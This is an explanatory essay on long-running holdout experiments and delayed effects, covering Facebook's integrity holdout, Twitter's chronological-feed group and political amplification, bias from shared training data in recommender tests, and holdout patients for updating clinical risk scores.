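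After one month, people in the group were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active. If Facebook had ended the experiment after a month, it would have concluded that its quality controls reduced activity.

The public evidence for this reversal is thin. The one-month figure comes from a 2019 internal document that former employee Frances Haugen leaked. The two-year result comes from *Broken Code*, a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues do not give the size of the group or of the later decline.

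The experiment probably underestimated the benefit of the controls. Publishers write for the whole audience, most of which still had the controls, so any reduction in the clickbait they produced also reached the held-out users. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for over four years, told Hendrix (2024) in the interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* that publishers had complained of putting out material they weren't proud of because Facebook's ranking rewarded it. In the notation used earlier, *c* was close to 1 for the part of the effect that came through publishers.

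### Similar reversals at Facebook and YouTube

Facebook saw a reversal in a notifications test that ran for more than a year and that it described publicly in 2022. One group received only the notifications Facebook judged relevant. YouTube saw another reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Cunningham and colleagues take the YouTube example from an account by the company's Cristos Goodrow in a book by the investor John Doerr, and they do not date the test.

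| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes many quality terms | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls at first | Time spent higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout group after three months |

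In all three cases, better quality reduced use at first and increased it later. The increase took less than three months to appear in one case and between one month and two years in another, and the companies could not have known from the early results how long to wait.

### Why an effect can change direction

One explanation is that people click on misleading headlines at first but trust them less after each disappointment. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People put more effort into rewording their searches to complete the same task, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. If a company had counted searches only in the first week, it could have concluded that the worse results were better.

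An effect can also reverse without anybody learning anything, because the mix of users changes. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, sets out a model in which new users join a service in every period and existing users leave at rates that depend on the quality of their recommendations and on how committed they are. In one of Ma's simulations, a new algorithm greatly improves recommendations for one segment of users and makes them slightly worse for the other. Equal numbers of four types of people join in each period, and the model implies these average stays:

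| Type of new user | Average stay under the old algorithm | Under the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse recommendations, committed | 16.0 periods | 13.5 |
| Slightly worse recommendations, less committed | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Much better recommendations, committed | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Much better recommendations, less committed | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| All new users | 7.1 | 6.9 |

In a test lasting one period, the share of users who leave falls from 14.1% to 13.6%, so the new algorithm looks like an improvement. The number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period, then falls and settles about 3.5% below it. The most committed users are the majority, and a small rise in their rate of leaving takes a long time to show.

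Ma's result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that this happened at Facebook. But it is a practical reason to keep assigning new users to a long experiment, as Pandora did, because a test limited to existing users can measure their behaviour correctly and still get the direction of the overall effect wrong.

### How often short tests get the direction wrong

Three reversals don't show that reversals are common. *Evaluating for the Long Term*, which Sigerson and colleagues published in August 2026, draws on a workshop of 26 experts, most of whom did not consider reversals a widespread problem. They thought published research exaggerates how common reversals are because a reversal makes a better story. In 2012, Microsoft researchers reported that they had searched the company's experiments for a statistically significant result that later became significant in the opposite direction and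 had found none.

The participants said reversals are more likely with three kinds of change. The first is a change to content quality or relevance, as in all the examples above. The second is "hyper-monetization" in games, where a company charges players so aggressively that revenue rises until they leave. The third is a change to pricing on services such as Airbnb, where some customers book further ahead than others, so a short test can misrepresent eventual bookings.

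An effect changes in size more often than it changes direction. At Pinterest, a test of badges raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after it began, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. In the ad experiments at Google and Pandora, the effects instead grew for months.

The simplest surrogate is an autosurrogate, the early effect on the same outcome that the company cares about later. Workshop participants said that it is often hard to beat with more elaborate formulas, but warned that it may perform poorly for rare events, new products and radical changes to existing ones. More elaborate formulas can do better in some cases. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix used 123 past tests to justify replacing its existing short-term measure with a weighted combination of several.

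#### What agreement in 95% of cases means

The best-known evidence for short tests comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analysed 200 experiments that tested 1,098 versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. For each version, they used the first 14 days of data to predict the effect over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. The predicted and measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion (better, worse or no significant difference) about 95% of the time.

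Much of this agreement was easy to achieve, because about 79% of the versions showed no significant effect at 63 days. A forecaster who always answered "no difference" would have been right that often. The forecasts did less well at identifying the versions that were significantly better. Of every 100 that proved significantly better at 63 days, the two-week forecast would have picked out 65, along with about 17 others that did not prove significantly better. It would never have led Netflix to launch a version that was significantly worse at 63 days.

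The outcome was also an average over all 63 days, including the 14 used for the forecast. If a new version raised viewing by 1% for 39 days and then lowered it by 1% for the remaining 24, the average would still be a gain of about 0.2%, although the effect had reversed. And 63 days is much shorter than two years. If the effect of the minimal integrity holdout reversed after eight months, the results at two weeks and two months would still have agreed.

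Zhang and colleagues conclude that short tests are probably the better choice for Netflix, and their reasoning is sound for finding improvements. A company that misses a third of its good ideas can make up for this by running about 53% more tests, and shortening tests from two months to two weeks could free enough capacity for up to 300% more. The reasoning doesn't apply to harm, because finding more improvements doesn't help people injured by a change that the company wrongly approved after a short test.

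#### Which experiments run for long enough

Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is limited. Long experiments are expensive, few companies have many of them, and those that exist are not a representative sample. Teams usually stop an ordinary experiment early if the effect is very large in either direction, and they reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Companies are especially quick to end tests that are going badly, so they have more long-run data on changes that looked good than on changes that looked bad. The workshop's consensus that reversals are rare therefore rests partly on the experience of people who seldom had the chance to observe one.

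Even a low error rate could matter, because a platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year and misjudges the direction of the effect in 1% of them makes 100 such mistakes. There is too little published evidence to tell whether the true rate is above or below 1%.

An early measure that has predicted a later one can also stop doing so once a company relies on it. One participant described "metric gaming", in which a team notices that people who are active at seven days tend to be active at 60 and then sends notifications every seven days. Seven-day activity rises, but it no longer predicts activity at 60 days as it did before.

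### Harms that nobody measures

The workshop concentrated on business outcomes such as the number of daily users and revenue. Its conclusions cannot simply be applied to depression, sleep or false beliefs. A simplified equation shows why:

$$\text{long-run effect} = \gamma s + \delta$$

Here *s* is the effect on the short-term measurement, *γ* is how much the long-term outcome changes for each unit of *s*, and *δ* is the effect on the long-term outcome through all other routes. A surrogate works if *δ* is close to zero and the company knows *γ*. In the minimal integrity holdout, *s* was a 0.4% rise in impressions, and *δ* (perhaps a loss of trust in the feed) was negative and eventually outweighed *γs*. Facebook could discover this because it was still recording activity two years later. A company that never records the long-term outcome cannot estimate *γ* or *δ*, so it cannot tell whether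 its surrogate works.

A harm that increases use is especially easy to overlook. Someone who sleeps badly because of a feed may well spend more time on it at night, and a company that tracks activity would count that as a success. The harm in the minimal integrity holdout was easier to detect because the worse product eventually lost activity, which Facebook already tracked.

Platforms can survey users directly, but Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as well-being and political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a major ranking change with a six-month holdout group and found no difference in general well-being. If half of those surveyed were in each group, the minimum detectable effect was about 0.018 standard deviations.

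An effect of 0.05 standard deviations can still matter across a large population. If well-being follows a bell curve and 10% of people fall below some threshold for serious distress, a drop of that size raises the share to about 10.9%. Among 100 million users, that is 900,000 more people below the threshold.

A company is more likely to detect slow harm if it asks users about specific experiences, such as social comparison or bullying, than about happiness in general. Hiding the number of likes on Instagram posts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. In 2020, Instagram also found that recent changes had made bullying less severe, though no less common, than in a holdout group.

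Averages can also hide harm to a minority. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes research in which sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods supplied 1.1% of what the median American adult saw on Facebook. But 23% of accounts received nearly 80% of this material. Removing a control on such sources could make little difference to most people but a large difference to the 53 million account holders who see the most material from them.

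Measuring a harm does not oblige a company to act. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* reports that state attorneys general presented evidence that Meta declined to hide like counts by default after it expected the change to cut its advertising revenue by 1%. Meta has long said the results were inconclusive. Its 2026 settlement with 47 states requires it to hide the counts for teenagers by default. TechSpot reports a similar dispute over Project Mercury, in which Meta asked people to leave Facebook for a week in 2020. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, but Meta ended the project and, according to court documents, attributed the results to negative press about social media.

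### Whether to withhold a protection

The people in the minimal integrity holdout saw more clickbait than other users because Facebook had picked their accounts at random. The published descriptions do not mention that Facebook told them about the experiment or asked for their consent. An extra clickbait article usually does little harm, but quality terms also limit misinformation, and a false medical claim can seriously harm someone who believes it.

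A holdout cannot show that a protection works unless some people in it suffer harm that the protection would have prevented. In the earlier example of a million held-out people and a harm that ordinarily affects 1 in 1,000, the smallest rise that the company can reliably detect is 9%, or about 90 additional cases. If the result persuades the company to keep the protection for its other 99 million users, the protection prevents about 8,900 cases a year among them.

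This is a strong argument for the holdout if the company would otherwise have dropped the protection, which was a real possibility at Facebook. The controls appeared to reduce activity, and Iyer told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade people to accept worse numbers now for a benefit two years away. The two-year result gave defenders of the controls an argument based on metrics the company already valued. But if Facebook would have kept the controls anyway, the held-out users went without them for very little benefit.

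Defenders of such experiments also point out that everyone is exposed to untested changes anyway. A company that launches a feature for all its users at once is experimenting without a comparison group, so it exposes more people and learns less. Horwitz gave an example in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Broken Code*. Until late 2019, Facebook had no working automated check on whether an experiment meant to increase growth also increased hate speech. When it introduced one, staff realised that six months of growth work had been undoing their efforts to improve the ranking.

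That argument justifies withholding a new and uncertain feature, since people keep what they had, but it is a much weaker defence of removing a protection that the company already believes in. Other users may also have faced untested changes, but they still had the quality controls. Some draft laws would require holdout groups but exempt protective changes.

The harm can also spread to people outside the group. A held-out user who sees more false stories may share them with friends whose feeds have all the quality controls. Those friends cannot consent either, and their exposure contaminates the comparison between the groups.

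Meta now publishes limits on a related practice, delaying action against a small sample of posts that break its rules. *Integrity holdouts*, updated in March 2026, sets a maximum delay of 28 days and rules out any delay for severe violations such as child exploitation imagery. (Another copy gives the maximum as seven days.) These limits reduce the harm, but a similar time limit would have ended the minimal integrity holdout while its members were still more active than other users. The company would have drawn the wrong conclusion, and people would have gone without the protection without yielding a useful finding.

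A better approach is to limit which controls the group loses instead of how long it goes without them. A company could withhold the clickbait term for two years but keep every control on medical misinformation and incitement, leave children out, and decide in advance how much measured harm would end the experiment. It could also ask for volunteers and assign them to groups at random. The comparison between those groups would be sound, although volunteers might differ from people who refuse. Telling people which group they are in could affect the results, because someone who expects more clickbait may read more carefully. A company could still tell all its users that it keeps such groups and let them opt out before the random assignment.

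The case for the experiment also depends on who learns the result. Jonathan Stray, one of Cunningham's co-authors, told Hendrix that companies keep such findings from one another as trade secrets, so smaller or newer platforms that don't run such huge experiments may not know about them. Facebook's users bore the burden of the minimal integrity holdout, but other companies and the public learned its results only through a leak and a journalist's book.

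## Twitter's chronological feed group

Until 2016, Twitter's home feed showed people the posts of the accounts they followed, newest first. That year Twitter (now X) introduced a recommender system that ranked posts by how likely each person was to engage with them and added some from accounts the person did not follow. The company kept a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the old feed. Four years later, this group still had nearly 2 million accounts active on a given day, and researchers used it to study whether the ranking favoured some political parties over others.

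According to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), the experiment started in June 2016 and randomly added new accounts as people created them. Each account kept its assignment for as long as it existed. For comparison, Twitter randomly picked another 4% of accounts, which had the same ranked feed as almost everyone else. People in this ranked group could switch to a newest-first feed on their phones, but the researchers still counted them as part of it.

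The chronological group was in effect a cumulative holdout for every change to the ranking after 2016, including improvements that Twitter based on earlier comparisons with the group.

### A business tool that answered a political question

Twitter created the group to improve its ranking and to check that the ranking kept working. The idea for the political study came more than three years later, in November 2019. The researchers could use the existing group instead of starting a new experiment and waiting, because Twitter had kept the group in place and had recorded which posts appeared on people's screens. They could not have answered their question with only records of clicks and time spent.

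Researchers can test hundreds of hypotheses on an old holdout group and publish the most striking result, which may be due to chance. At the start, Huszár and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses about abusive posts, polarisation and misinformation, but they did not make the document public. In June 2020 they decided to focus on political content because it had better outside data.

Twitter's legal and privacy teams reviewed the study in place of an ethics board and decided that it didn't require further notice to users or their consent. Several departments, including public policy and investor relations, had to approve the paper before publication. Huszár and colleagues report that none of these departments asked for changes, but Twitter could have blocked publication.

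### The amplification ratio

The researchers counted how many people in each group saw at least one post from a given set on a given day. The set might be all posts by one party's legislators. Seeing a post meant having at least half of it on screen for at least half a second. The amplification of the set is

$$a = \left(\frac{n_r + 1}{4n_c + 4} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

where $n_r$ is the number of people in the ranked group who saw a post from the set and $n_c$ is the number in the chronological group. The 4 allows for the ranked group being four times as large. The added 1 and 4 keep the fraction defined on days when nobody in the chronological group sees a post.

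Suppose 1,000 people in the chronological group and 6,000 in the ranked group see a party's posts. If people in both groups were equally likely to see them, the ranked group's count would be 4,000. The amplification is 6,001/4,004 − 1, so a person with the ranked feed is about 50% more likely to see something from the party.

If the ranked feed brings people back to Twitter more often, amplification rises for nearly every account. Differences in amplification between parties are therefore more informative than any one party's level.

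#### Results for legislators

Huszár and colleagues examined posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany between April and August 2020. They required at least 100,000 accounts per country in the chronological group, which ruled out Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands. The group was drawn from all of Twitter's users but was still too small in those countries for a reliable analysis.

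In six of the seven countries, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Parties on the far left and far right were generally amplified less than moderate parties in the same country, contrary to a common belief that such algorithms favor the extremes.

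When the researchers calculated amplification for each legislator separately, they found no significant association with party. This can be consistent with the party-level result because legislators' audiences overlap. Suppose every legislator reaches 100 people on the chronological feed and 200 on the ranked one, after adjusting for the size of the groups. If two members of one party reach separate audiences on both feeds, their combined audience grows from 200 to 400, and the party's amplification is 100%. If the ranked feed instead shows both members to the same 200 people, their combined audience stays at 200, and the party's amplification is zero even though each member's is 100%.

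#### Results for news outlets

Huszár and colleagues analysed about 100 million posts with links to news articles and grouped them by the outlet's political leaning, using ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. The results depended partly on which ratings they used. With the AllSides ratings, the ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and outlets on the right marginally more than outlets on the left. With the Ad Fontes ratings, the most left-wing outlets had relatively low amplification, at 10.5%, and most other categories differed little.

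Random assignment shows that the ranking caused the extra exposure, but not why right-wing parties gained more. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, 2025) compared ranked and chronological feeds that 806 Americans had seen in February 2023, after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Right-leaning accounts again gained more from the ranking, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for posting style, verification status and attention from Musk. Accounts that posted more agitating content gained visibility. This link between agitating content and visibility is a correlation from a later period, so it may not explain the 2020 results.

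### Contamination through other people's posts

People with the chronological feed still read what everyone else writes and shares. If a woman sees a politician's post in her ranked feed and reposts it, her followers in the chronological group can see it too. Huszár and colleagues expected such effects to shrink the difference between the groups, so the true amplification is probably larger than they reported.

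Suppose a party's posts would reach 1,000 people in the chronological group if nobody on Twitter had a ranked feed, and that they reach 8,000 people in the ranked group, which is four times as large. The posts reach twice the share of people in the ranked group, so the true amplification is 100%. If reposts by people with ranked feeds carry the posts to another 250 people in the chronological group, the measured amplification falls to 60%.

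This could also distort the comparison between parties. If people repost one party's posts more than another's, the first party's measured amplification shrinks more, so two parties with the same true amplification would appear to differ. Huszár and colleagues did not try to correct for this because they thought no available method could guarantee an unbiased estimate.

Twitter users may also change what they write in response to the ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) found that posts selected by Twitter's ranking expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than posts in the chronological feed, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents. If politicians respond by writing more angry posts, their followers will see them on either feed, just as publishers' clickbait reached Facebook's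 held-out users. By the dilution rule, a comparison between the groups would miss almost all of this effect.

Members of the chronological group still received suggestions of accounts to follow, personalised search results and notifications about posts. If the suggested accounts favoured one party, people in both groups would have followed more of that party's politicians. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of ranking the home feed.

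### Contamination through shared training data

A recommender system learns from its users' behaviour. In an ordinary A/B test, the company trains the models behind both versions on data from all users, so users' behaviour on the new version changes what the old version recommends. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

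A simplified version of their model shows how it arises. Let *q* be how well a version performs with a given set of data, and let *d* be the value of the data that it collects when everyone uses it. The effect of switching everybody from the old version to the new one is

$$\text{true effect} = (q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}}) + (d_{\text{new}} - d_{\text{old}})$$

In a test with pooled data, both versions learn from the same pool. If the pool is equally useful to both, the value of the data cancels out:

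$$\text{measured effect} = q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose a new version shows everyone a few untested videos. This reduces viewing by a minute per person per day, but the data helps the system find better videos, which adds three minutes once everyone has the new version. Launching it would therefore raise viewing by two minutes. In the test, however, people on the old version benefit from the same discoveries, so the new version appears to reduce viewing by a minute.

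Comparing the two groups can also miss harm that affects both. If the shared model learns from people's reactions to a new version that alarming videos hold attention, it will recommend more of them to the holdout group as well.

Brennan and colleagues found signs of symbiosis bias in a test on a large commercial recommender system. Some countries received a version that promoted recently published items, while others kept the ordinary one. People in the countries with the ordinary version also consumed more of the new items, and the increase was larger where their tastes overlapped more with those of the treated countries. The treated countries showed almost no such relationship. Brennan and colleagues do not regard this correlation across countries as rigorous proof.

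#### Separating the data

The obvious remedy is to train each version only on data from its own group. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, simulated this for a platform with short and long videos. The platform scores each video as its predicted viewing time plus a multiple of the predicted chance that the viewer finishes it. The test lowers that multiple from 10 to 9, which favours long videos. More data about long videos then enters the shared pool and alters the predictions for both groups.

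Si ran the simulated test 100 times, with 1.28 million users each time, and compared four ways of training the models. He also ran tests of two identical versions, in which any significant difference is a false alarm and should occur about 5% of the time. These are the results for the share of short videos that people saw:

| Training method | Average error (percentage points) | Spread between runs (standard deviation, percentage points) | False alarms with identical versions |
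|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Models frozen at the start | 1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate data for each group | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Separating the data removed most of the average error but made each individual result much less reliable. Each model learned from half the data, and chance differences in what it learned affected everyone in its group at once. The usual standard error treats users as independent, so it was about fifteen times too small. The experiment was like a comparison of two whole towns rather than of many separate people.

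Unequal groups increase the error with separate data. When Si gave the new version to only 20% of users, that error averaged 1.9 points, slightly more than the 1.7 points with pooled data. A model trained on a 1% holdout group would have even less data to learn from, and the older version could look bad for that reason alone.

A company can reduce this problem by choosing an equally small random group for the new version and training a separate copy on that group's data alone, so that both versions have the same shortage of data. Brennan and colleagues warn that the shortage may still affect one algorithm more than the other. Si adds that a difference between two versions trained on little data may not predict how they would differ at full size.

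The other methods also have drawbacks. Si's weighted training uses all the data but gives more weight to observations that were likely to come from the group in question. It was accurate on average but produced too many false alarms. Freezing the old model keeps the new group's data out, but over several years the model would get no training on new videos. Holding out whole countries keeps most of the data separate and leaves both models enough to train on, but the results are less precise.

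Twitter avoided most of these difficulties. It excluded the chronological group's data when it trained its ranking models, and a newest-first feed has no ranking model that could learn from other users. If a company instead keeps people on an older recommender system and continues to train it, that system could learn from other users.

### Carry-over in the X experiment

Past exposure can also contaminate a comparison. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this without X's cooperation. In 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample had 4,965 people.

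Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers analyzed these two groups separately, comparing people in each group who switched to the other feed with those who stayed on their original feed.

Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The experiment found no effect on which party people supported or on how much they disliked the other side.

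Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, although the sample was large enough to detect an effect half the size of the shift from switching it on. About three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, and the reported figures imply a minimum detectable effect of about 0.06 standard deviations.

#### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

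Gauthier and colleagues trace the persistence to the accounts that people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had a larger share of posts by political activists, and less than half the chronological feed's share of posts by news organisations.

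People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing in their feeds even if they later went back to the chronological setting. To check this, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic setting with those of people who had stayed on the chronological one. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the first group. The confidence interval was wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because few people ran the extension.

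People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so their chronological feeds were still full of accounts they had chosen while using the algorithm.

But the two comparisons involved different people, so the experiment did not show the same users changing their minds and then failing to change back. People who chose the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated and used X more for news. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured ones, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it.

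The experiment also does not show how long the effect lasts. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), points out that it could grow or fade. She adds that the sample contained only regular users, so it cannot show how the algorithm would affect someone new to X.

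### Meta's 2020 election experiments

The X results offer an explanation for puzzling null results from several large experiments that academics and Meta ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which consenting users received a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes over three months.

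Other changes to the feed had similarly little effect. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023), researchers reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 people. None of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs changed detectably. In another experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, wrote that this reduced their political knowledge and that none of the changes reduced polarisation (quoted in Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, 2023).

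All these experiments took something away from people who already used Facebook or Instagram. Participants who moved to a chronological feed kept the friends, pages and groups they had accumulated under the algorithm. If Facebook's algorithm had influenced which ones they chose, and those choices had influenced their opinions, three months without the algorithm might have changed very little.

Gauthier and colleagues note that experiments in which people left Facebook have found some political effects. One in 2018 reduced polarisation. This fits their explanation, because people who leave Facebook also stop seeing the accounts they follow there. But Meta's feed experiment had no group that switched the algorithm on, so it cannot confirm that the explanation holds for Facebook. X in 2023 also differed from Facebook in 2020 in its owner, its users and the content its algorithm promoted, and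 any of these could explain the different results.

The comparison condition in Meta's experiment also changed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. People on the ordinary feed therefore received an unusually protective version for part of the study. Bagchi and colleagues argue that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm reduces political misinformation compared with a chronological feed. Measuring harm with a holdout group requires a dated record of changes to the version that everyone else has.

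### Withdrawing a system and never having had it

A comparison group of people who have stopped using a system measures something different from a group who never used it. Suppose a system causes 10 additional cases of some harm per 1,000 people over a year, and 8 of the 10 persist for months after people stop using it. Soon after some users stop, the comparisons would look like this:

| Groups compared | Difference per 1,000 people |
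|---|---|
| People still using the system and people who never used it | 10 |
| People still using the system and people who stopped | 2 |
| People who stopped and people who never used it | 8 |

A researcher who only withdrew the system would find a fifth of the harm and need about 25 times as many people to detect it. A withdrawal experiment can detect less of the harm when more of it persists, and would detect none if all 10 cases persisted.

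Withdrawal experiments test whether removing the system now would help its existing users. Based on the evidence from Meta and X, a chronological feed would probably do little to change existing users' political attitudes within two or three months. That is useful to a regulator considering whether to require one, but it does not show whether the algorithm influenced those attitudes in the first place.

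Twitter's chronological group was much better suited to that second question because none of its accounts had ever had a ranked home feed. The older accounts dated from before the ranking existed, and the newer ones entered the group at sign-up. In the X experiment, the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. Since the algorithmic feed was the default, many had probably used it before, so the experiment may have underestimated the effect of a first exposure. Huszár and colleagues could have avoided both problems by surveying Twitter's group about its political views, but they measured only which posts people saw.

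The political scientist Kevin Munger wrote that Meta's experiments could not change the platform's history or the effects on the people who create its content. The same limit applies to Twitter's group.

A company that did not choose a holdout group before launch can still randomly assign new accounts to one afterwards, but people who join late may differ from earlier users and may already have used a rival product.

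## Patients without a risk score

A medical risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a patient is to develop an illness or need hospital care. Doctors use it to decide whom to treat or watch more closely. Hospitals keep retraining these models as patients and practice change, according to *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026). But doctors act on the old score before each update, so hospitals train the new model on data from patients whose care the old score has already changed.

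One proposed remedy is a holdout group of patients for whom nobody calculates a risk score. Its main purpose is to supply clean training data, unlike the groups at Facebook and Twitter, but it can also show whether the score helps or harms patients.

### Why a successful score spoils its own update

Suppose 1,000 patients with high blood pressure visit a clinic each year, and a preventive drug cuts their risk of a certain illness from 20% to 5%. Doctors prescribe the drug to anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, and the clinic retrains the model every year on that year's records.

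| Year | Score for these patients | Do doctors treat them? | Cases among the 1,000 | Risk according to the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | No | 200 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | Yes | 50 | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | No | 200 | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | Yes | 50 | 5% |

In year 2, the score prevents 150 cases. The records for that year therefore show that people with high blood pressure rarely fall ill, and the retrained model gives them a low score. That score is accurate for patients whose doctors saw a high score and treated them, but doctors who now see the low score stop treatment.

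Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare this to dropping flu vaccination because vaccination has made flu look harmless. In their notation, *X* stands for a patient's characteristics, *Y* for the illness and *ρ*₀ for the first score. The first model estimates the risk $E[Y \mid X]$, while the second estimates

$$E[Y \mid X, \text{do}(\rho_0(X))]$$

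where "do" means that someone calculated the first score and gave it to doctors. Replacing the first score removes the condition under which the second estimate was correct.

Under simplifying assumptions, Liley and colleagues prove that with repeated retraining, the risk score either swings between two values, as in the table, or settles. It swings if doctors respond so strongly that a small rise in the score lowers the patient's later risk by more than that rise.

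A risk score can settle at a wrong value after repeated updates. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat a share of such patients equal to the score. The first score is 50%, so they treat half, and the average risk falls to 30%. That becomes the next score, and later updates give 38%, then 35%, and eventually about 36%. The score then matches the illness rate in the records every year, but it understates the untreated risk, so doctors treat fewer patients than they would if they knew that risk.

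The opposite error can also occur. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a case in which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the patient's predicted chance of death is high, and the patient then dies. Retraining on such records would confirm the prediction.

A hospital can't rule out this kind of harm by checking that its score remains accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm a group of patients and still distinguish well between those who will and won't have the outcome. If doctors gave up too early on patients with high scores, the hospital could see that similar patients in a randomly chosen group without scores survived more often.

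Each way of updating a score without a holdout has a weakness. Training only on patients who received a score but no treatment is unreliable, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. Adjusting for the treatment each patient received requires a record of everything doctors did in response to the score, including extra appointments and advice. A health service could instead fix the response to each score in advance, but that would take the decision away from doctors.

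### How many patients to hold out

*Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a procedure. Shortly before each update, the health service picks a fresh random set of patients. Doctors treat these patients using their own judgment, without a risk score, and the health service trains the new model only on these patients' records.

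If the clinic in the example held out a random tenth of its patients in year 2, the group would include about 100 people with high blood pressure. About 20 of them would fall ill, so the new model would correctly put their risk at 20%. With the score, only five would have fallen ill, so getting an accurate update this way would lead to about 15 extra cases.

A larger holdout gives a more accurate score but leaves more people without one. Let *N* be the total number of patients and *n* the number held out. Let $k_1$ be the average cost per patient without a score and $k_2(n)$ the average cost per patient with a score trained on *n* records. The cost might be the number of illnesses, or it might include the expense and side effects of treatment. The total is

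$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)(N - n)$$

At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

$$k_1 - k_2(n) = -k_2'(n)(N - n)$$

The left side is the loss from moving one more patient into the holdout, and the right side is everyone else's gain from the slightly better score. The holdout is the best size when the two are equal.

Suppose $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2(n) = 0.8 + 10/\sqrt{n}$, so that even a perfectly trained score would lower the cost by only 20%. Then $k_2'(n) = -5/n^{3/2}$, and the condition becomes

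$$0.2 - \frac{10}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{5(N-n)}{n^{3/2}}, \quad\text{or}\quad 0.2\,n^{3/2} = 5(N+n)$$

With 100,000 patients, the solution is about 20,900, or 21% of them. The total cost at different sizes is:

| Patients held out (of 100,000) | Cost per patient with a score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.116 | 111,500 |
| 2,500 | 1.000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.900 | 91,000 |
| 20,900 | 0.869 | 89,700 |
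| 40,000 | 0.850 | 91,000 |

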